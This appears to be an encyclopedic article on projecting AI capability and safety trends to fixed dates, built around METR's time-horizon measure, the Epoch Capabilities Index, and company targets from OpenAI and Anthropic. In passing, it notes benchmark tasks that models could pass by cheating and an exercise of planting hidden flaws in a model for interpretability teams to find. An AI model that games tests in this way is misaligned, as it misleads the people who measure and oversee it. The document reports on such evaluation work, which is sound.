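# Extrapolating AI capability and safety trends to fixed target dates

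## What a projection to a fixed date consists of

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. The best-known case in computing is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling at a steady pace and predicted that this would continue. The pattern held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express. Researchers now apply this method to AI systems. They might ask whether a system will be able to do a month of programming work by the end of 2028, or whether driverless cars will have fewer than an agreed number of injury crashes per million miles by 2030.

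A projection to a fixed date starts with an *indicator*, a quantity measured over time, such as a crash rate or a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). The *target* is the level that the indicator should reach, and the *target date* is the day by which it should get there. The *series* is the list of past measurements with their dates. Work on capabilities often keeps only the *frontier series*, the systems that beat every earlier system when they appeared, because a weak new model has little bearing on what the best ones can do. The *curve* is a formula with a few free numbers that the forecaster adjusts until it passes close to the past measurements. Finally, the projection includes a statement of *uncertainty*, both because the past measurements are noisy and because the future may not resemble the past.

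A forecaster can fix the target and estimate when the trend curve will reach it, or fix the date and estimate how high the curve will be by then. If the curve only rises, both approaches always give the same answer about whether the target will be met in time. But they express uncertainty in different units (years for the first, points or minutes for the second), and the same uncertainty can look alarming in one unit and harmless in the other.

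Two indicators recur in projections of general AI capability: the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### The time horizon

An AI system's *time horizon* is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

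The first step is to measure how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest require a single decision, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. Some tasks take a full working day or more. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the longer tasks, and its own staff timed the very short ones. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of a single very slow attempt.

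These timings are rougher than they look on a chart. Of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and the average includes only those. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks, and they set the machine-learning research tasks at eight hours each because that was the time allotted.

Next, the AI system attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of task length:

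p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a slope very close to 1 (with natural logarithms), which simplifies the formula to p = h / (h + t). The model's estimated chance of success is therefore 80% on a 15-minute task (59/74) and 11% on an eight-hour task (59/539). Across the models in the paper, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate omits important information.

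METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects a few misreadings of the term "time horizon". The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI system is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. A system with that horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The comparison is with a person who is new to the project. On five real jobs that Kwa and colleagues took from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

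Each point in the series also has its own measurement error. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could establish an upper limit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

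A single benchmark makes a poor long-run indicator, because at first every system scores near zero and a year or two later every good one scores near 100%. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets round this by joining many short series into one long one. It is a single capability score that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it, which resembles the item response theory that psychologists use to relate a person's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a right answer. In the ECI, difficulty belongs to a whole benchmark:

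score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. For a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5, so the benchmark separates them well. With the same slope and a difficulty of 3.5, GPT-5 drops to 7% and GPT-4 falls below 1%, so the scores would hardly distinguish GPT-4 from a much weaker system.

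Ho and colleagues estimated model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, using a least-squares fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

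The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. The researchers therefore pinned one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI rescales the published index, so its numbers look different. Anthropic keeps a version of its own, the AECI, which METR used in a November 2026 investigation of the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

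Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe capability. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. This may not matter much for tracking the frontier as a whole, but it matters more if the target is a particular skill.

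Among frontier models, the score rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues projected that it would reach about 4.4 units in October 2028. Because these units are hard to interpret, the paper also converts a score C to a time horizon of roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. For GPT-5 this gives three hours, close to METR's direct measurement. Under this conversion, adding the same amount to the score each year multiplies the time horizon by the same factor each year.

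### Doubling times and a worked date

Growth of that second kind is exponential, meaning the indicator multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. The *doubling time* is how long the indicator takes to double. On an ordinary chart, such a series looks almost flat for years and then shoots up, which makes it hard to judge by eye. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 100 hours. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

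A short calculation by Kwa and colleagues shows most of the steps in a projection. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. The target was one month of human work, which they took as 167 working hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 257 times o1's horizon, so the horizon has to double about eight times. At 218 days per doubling, this takes about 4.8 years, which gives a date in the autumn of 2029.

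At the same rate, the horizon would double five times between December 2024 and December 2027, from 39 minutes to 32 times that, or about 21 hours.

The projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. If o1's true horizon were half the measured figure, the date would slip by one doubling, about seven months, and even a tenfold error would delay it by only two years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years. So if METR's tasks are too easy, or its human testers too slow, the effect on the projected date is limited as long as the error is the same for every model.

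### The projection of March 2025

The current practice of projecting AI capability to a date on a time-horizon chart starts with the Kwa paper. The project began with nine models from 2023 and 2024. In the early results, the horizon seemed to double about every six months, with very wide error bars, or about every three months if only the 2024 models counted. The researchers wanted a longer series, but older models such as GPT-2 failed every task that took a person more than a minute. So they wrote 66 tasks that took 30 seconds or less, to include some the older models could pass, and extended the series back to 2019.

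The finished series contained about a dozen frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their 50% horizons gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days. A fit to only the 2023–2025 models, without the very short tasks, gave 191 days. This similar result is only modestly reassuring, because the two series share their later models.

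METR chose as its target the ability to complete, with 50% success, tasks that take a person a month. A system that could do most of what a knowledge worker does in a month could write large applications or make new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so such a system might be able to learn a job as a new employee does. The projection applies only to software and research tasks, because METR measured no others.

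The projected date was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. To get the interval, the researchers randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, added random noise to the human timings, varied the settings of the fit, and recorded when each new trend line crossed 167 hours. The interval shows how far the date could move if the trend continues and noise in the data is the only source of error. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from other sources.

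Part of that is the gap between test tasks and real work. The researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or real-time coordination with others. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, which is what matters most for the slope. But even the messiest tasks scored only 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

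The rest is the possibility of a *regime change*: a lasting change in the process behind the data, which alters the level or the slope of the trend. Examples would be a new training method that makes every later model improve faster, a shortage of computing power that slows everybody down, or AI systems taking over a large part of AI research. Kwa and colleagues discuss all three as real possibilities, but resampling old data cannot estimate their probability. One surprisingly good model is not a regime change, since the next may fall back to the trend line.

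Progress since 2024 has been faster than the seven-month line, and METR (2026) has rebuilt the task set and recalculated the horizons. The full title of METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Other ways to forecast, and who uses this one

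Extrapolation is one of several forecasting methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares it with the others, mostly as ways to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people).

Expert surveys ask researchers for a date or a probability. They can cover things that nobody has measured and draw on knowledge that charts don't capture, but the answers vary with the wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour, it was 2116. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's predictions, and their forecasts change faster in response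 to news. The Metaculus median for general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using a looser definition than many others.

Some models project a date from the inputs that drive AI progress, such as computation and investment. The best known, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates how much computation would match a human brain and projects when that much will be affordable. Its median date was around 2050. Unlike a simple trend line, such a model can account for a change in its inputs, such as a cut in investment. However, it relies on assumptions about how inputs translate into abilities that nobody has tested. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions move the projected date by decades.

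Extrapolation projects the measured ability directly, and anyone with the data can redo the fit and check it against the next model released. It doesn't explain why the trend rises, so, as Sarma and colleagues note, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. In practice, forecasters on Metaculus can look at METR's chart, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

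Many people rely on the results. The Indian Express describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration, and AI companies competing for the highest time horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Many AI developers have committed to basing safeguards on measured capabilities, which gives them a reason to want warning of when their systems will reach a threshold. Sarma and colleagues want governments to do something similar, and suggest that planners revisit their assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

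Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project's praise for the chart in order to disagree with it. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers, so the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He has a strong case about what the levels mean, and METR concedes part of it in its own warnings. The slope is harder to dismiss. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, the line shifts but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the times were wrong by different factors for short and long tasks, which could happen because few people have the time or patience to finish the long ones.

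## Stating the target so that it can be judged

The target METR set in March 2025, a month of human work at 50% success, can be plotted on a chart, so anyone can see how far away it is. Few announced targets are this definite. When a company promises an "AI researcher" by a certain month, people can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the company kept its promise. Most of these disputes come from things that nobody settled beforehand: the indicator, the threshold, which systems count, what the date refers to, who decides, and what happens if the indicator changes.

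A target such as "a 50% time horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2028" must specify both the hours and the success rate. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that people overlook the success rate. The best model on METR's chart had reached about 16 hours at 50% success, but the 80% figures are much lower, and there are no data for 95% or 99%. The forecaster must also choose between METR's central estimate and the lower end of its confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6 passed a ten-hour target on its central estimate of 12 hours but missed it on its lower bound of 5. Comparisons with people must specify which people, since "as good as human forecasters" could mean the average member of the public or the best professionals.

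AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A target that counts internal systems will therefore be met earlier, but outsiders can't check it without the company's help. The date is also ambiguous. A model released in mid-December 2028 may not have a METR score until February 2029, so whether it counts toward an end-of-2028 target depends on whether the date refers to release or measurement. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in those two months.

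Indicators also change under the forecaster's feet. METR has rebuilt its task set, and Epoch AI has moved the ECI to a different statistical model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. A target can name the version it means, but the publisher may stop updating that version. It is safer to tie the target to known systems. A system as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4, for example, would score 3.70 on the original ECI paper's scale. If Epoch AI stretches or shifts the scale, the number changes but the target stays where it was. (A new method that moved GPT-4 relative to GPT-5 would still cause trouble.)

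Someone then has to judge whether the target was met, and a company that judges itself can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the threshold, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

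### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two targets with dates but no indicators for judging whether they had been met. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

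On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a "research intern" as AI that "can" do clearly specified research work "under human direction". The definition extends to jobs on which an experienced person would spend a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That's true, but OpenAI did not invent the "few days" to fit the result. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had already described the intern in those terms in March.

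OpenAI's definition gives a task length but no success rate, so the word "can" is ambiguous. It could describe a system that finishes one three-day task in twenty or one that finishes nineteen.

Most of the figures OpenAI published in September measure activity. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

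The success rates are more useful. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each delegated task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded, and it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. However, in the last six months of data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This fits the phrase "under human direction", but the claim was about a few days of work, and eight hours is only one working day.

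OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports in more detail that agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons gives rough estimates from these rates for other task lengths. In this table, the first two columns of figures are OpenAI's. The rest come from drawing the curve through them, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

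| 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon | Implied success at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | 3% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 17% |

If the curve holds that far out, then a month after the announcement OpenAI's agents were finishing about one in six tasks that take three working days. The company can therefore defend its claim as worded. But anyone who took "intern" to mean a system that usually finishes a three-day assignment would say OpenAI missed its target.

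The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI's agents are therefore already a good intern for a researcher who mostly monitors training runs, but not for one who writes inference code.

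*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, states that OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher in November, up from 0.5. This figure does not belong to the same series as September's 3.1, because OpenAI calculated the September figure per workday of human labour and the November figure per researcher per calendar day. The 84% difference between them therefore does not measure growth over those two months.

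### What would count as an AI researcher

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) under human supervision, with each improvement helping with the next. Heaven describes the goal as a full system of many cooperating agents, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI has not set a threshold for judging whether it has met this goal, though several could be drawn from its own data.

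Task length is the obvious measure to use. In the table, the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Seventeen more months at that pace would bring it to about 23 hours in March 2028. OpenAI's agents would then succeed about half the time on tasks of the length the intern's definition already mentions. They would not reach 50% success on month-long projects until about the middle of 2029. At 80% success, extrapolating from the same two dates gives a horizon of only half an hour in March 2028. Projections from two dates deserve little weight, but these show how much OpenAI left undecided when it named a date without a success rate.

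OpenAI could instead count ideas. According to Infobae, its researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Staff who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. If a "legitimate" researcher is someone who has ideas worth testing, these accounts are the most important evidence, but they come from a handful of interviews. One of the researchers interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

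A third candidate is the pace of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. A good automated researcher ought to speed up progress. But more computing power would too, and OpenAI warns that the tasks agents can't do will become the bottleneck as agents take over the rest.

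These three measures could easily produce three different results in March 2028. OpenAI would gain more than its critics from choosing one now, because a verdict based on a definition it had published more than a year earlier would be much harder to dismiss.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a post of 21 November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used the companies' data to criticize the time-horizon chart itself. Naam calculated that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Benchmark estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam estimated that the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100, and argued that the gap was widening.

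Naam raised the success rates behind the OpenAI figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. Using OpenAI's published rates without any adjustment, the curve in the table gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the horizon would rise to 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes, and the gap with the benchmark estimate would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold. The adjustment could therefore raise the horizon to several hours only if a very large share of the tasks were impossible.

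The exact figure of 33 deserves less trust, because both of OpenAI's groups of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes and the result depends heavily on the slope between them. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. At 40%, it would be two minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.4 hours because it lies close to the data. Google's figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

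Defenders of the benchmark reply that the two kinds of task length measure different things. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's staff know their own code. On METR's own repository, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Naam accepts a difference of up to tenfold but argues that it can't explain factors of 33 and 41. Adjusting for METR's range still leaves a gap of about two to eight times.

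Some of that remainder must come from the tasks. Benchmark tasks need clear success conditions, as Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, noted in an earlier essay on METR's chart, and a lot of office work has none. Todd answered that AI systems are improving at a similar rate on METR's messier tasks, which suggests that they will get to messy work later rather than never. This would be a good answer if the gap stayed constant, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or less than two years at four months each.

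Whether it stays constant again depends on the success rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon should have grown three- to fourfold between March and October. In the table, the workplace horizon grew 2.6-fold at 50% success and only 1.3-fold at 80%. That supports Naam, strongly at 80% and weakly at 50%. But METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose new ones every day. OpenAI warns that the researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates exaggerate progress if the researchers learned what agents are good at, and understate it if they handed over harder work. OpenAI did find in September that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

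Despite these problems, the workplace figures are the better indicator for a target about automating research at OpenAI. Naam is right that people should stop reading benchmark hours as hours of office work. A fixed set of tasks is still better for tracking the same ability from year to year. A target in hours should specify whether it means a newcomer's hours or an experienced employee's.

### A threshold on the rate of progress

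Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, has another kind of threshold. The 2025 text covers AI that can cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", meaning growth in training computation, with better algorithms counted as extra computation. Anthropic defined "dramatic" as two years of progress in one, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold is 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. Naam describes it more simply as AI doubling the pace of progress.

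Anthropic's threshold has no target date because Anthropic isn't promising to reach it. Stronger safeguards are due whenever AI crosses it, whether that is next month or in ten years. The threshold has an indicator, a level and a baseline period, which is more than either of OpenAI's targets had. The baseline matters a great deal because the threshold is double the average rate of progress over 2018–2024. A company could double last year's pace without reaching that level, or may already have reached it by keeping up a fast pace.

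The target is still difficult to judge from outside. Companies don't routinely publish their effective computation, and the wording requires AI to cause the acceleration, so the same result from a larger budget wouldn't count. Anthropic did let METR investigate, and by Naam's account, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the recent rise in Anthropic's capability index at 1.9 times its earlier pace. But METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's independent verdict.

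### Safety goals with a date and no indicator

Safety research has the opposite problem, because its targets have clear dates but no measure of progress to plot. In July 2023, OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. It promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI set a loose test of success, which was that a solution would have to convince researchers in machine learning and safety. But it gave no quantity that should rise or fall along the way, so nobody could have said in 2025 whether the work was on schedule. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

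The four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities. This suggests that the problem was not close to solved. The 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then have it do much of the work. OpenAI now expects its automated researcher, which it says could also work on alignment, by March 2028, eight months after the whole problem was due to be solved.

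Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a narrower goal in an April 2025 essay. He wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces its answers, to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The date is ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. "Most" is also hard to judge, because nobody has a complete list of what might be wrong with a model. Without one, nobody can measure how close the goal is to being met.

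The target could easily be made measurable. Amodei's essay described an exercise in which one team deliberately put a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it, some of them with interpretability tools. Anthropic could repeat this every six months with new hidden flaws and publish the share that teams found using those tools alone. The results would apply only to flaws that somebody had thought to plant, but they would form a dated series of measurements.

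## Building the series of measurements

If Anthropic repeated its hidden-flaw exercise every six months, it could build a new series with the same conditions from the first measurement. Forecasters usually have to use measurements that other people made for other reasons. They have to decide which ones to keep, how to date them and what to do when the test changes halfway through, and each of these decisions can change the slope of the trend.

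### Which systems to include

Whether a series includes all systems or only frontier ones matters because the mix of tested models changes over time. Few people went back to test the weak models of 2019, but companies now release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and evaluators test some of them. In a series of all systems, these small models pull down the recent end of the line and make progress look slower. The effect has been modest on METR's data. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to 32 models that METR had measured by November 2025 and found that the 80% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months. METR's own line, which uses only frontier models and the 50% horizon, gave a doubling time of 6.4 months over nearly the same period.

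The frontier series has its own upward bias, because a model enters it by beating every earlier measurement, and a record measurement usually overstates the model's capability slightly. If the overstatement stays about the same size, the whole line is slightly too high but its slope is unaffected. If the measurements get noisier over time, as METR's did in 2026, the latest records are overstated the most and the line is too steep.

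Restricting the series to one developer can make a much bigger difference. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's best horizon rose from 94 minutes (o3, April 2025) to 173 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025), doubling about every eight months. Anthropic's rose from 56 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) to 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025), doubling in under four months. Each rate comes from only two points, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so neither rate is reliable enough to extrapolate. A company's horizon can also rise quickly because the company is catching up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record to catching up. A one-company series suits a target about that company, but a target that any company could meet needs data from all of them.

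The choice of which models to include can be arbitrary. In a paper mainly about economics, O'Neill and colleagues projected AI capabilities to 2030 using only the 10 of METR's 32 models with "gpt" in their names. This excluded every model from other companies, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which set records when they came out. It kept gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released in the same week as GPT-5. Five of the ten were versions of GPT-4. From the resulting trend line, they concluded that AI would be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, although they had extrapolated the length of tasks, not capability as a whole.

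Using only GPT models did little visible harm, since their trend line doubles about every seven months, close to the 6.8 months for all 32 models. But the close match was luck, and the same filter on 2026 data would remove Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which both set records in the first half of that year.

Deciding whether to include internal models is harder, because outsiders usually can't get the data, though METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is an exception. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found a speed-up from October 2025 onwards using test scores that included three unreleased models, all better than any public model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise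 kept the same pace. In his view, the internal models rule this out, and they raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

Mixing public and internal models can also create a false appearance of acceleration, because companies finish models some time before releasing them. Suppose the indicator doubles every six months and companies release each model three months after finishing it. If the forecaster dates public models by release and internal ones by completion, the internal models will sit half a doubling, or about 40%, above the public models' trend line even though the pace hasn't changed.

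METR plots models by release date, and using test dates instead would distort the series badly. Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-2 more than five years after its release, so a chart by test date would compress most of the progress since 2019 into a year or two. The distortion is smaller for recent models but still serious. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. METR published the two estimates on 4 and 20 February 2026, so plotting by publication date would make the doubling appear to take 16 days instead of two months.

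The record also has gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and as of its May 2026 update it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Because there are many defensible ways to build a series, it makes sense to try several and check whether the slope stays similar, as Epoch AI did with four versions of its data when it looked for an acceleration.

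### When the tasks change

In January 2026, METR released a revision of its measurements called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and it changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. Most of the removals and changes were to tasks that had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or that a model could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests.

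METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, for the seven models with published figures on both sets of tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
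| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revised time horizons were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks and 91-fold on the revised ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is enough to bring a distant target date much closer, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The two fits used largely the same models. The new software explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the revised tasks with both the old and new systems, and o3, for example, scored 116 minutes on the old one and 119 on the new.

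METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Two tasks that take a person four hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, since one might involve a lot of routine typing and the other a subtle bug. If the long tasks METR adds are easier for AI than their length suggests, the measured horizons of recent models go up. If it removes short tasks that were unusually easy for AI, the measured horizons of older models go down. Either change makes progress look faster on the chart, even though the models are the same.

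The same thing can happen within a fixed set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models.

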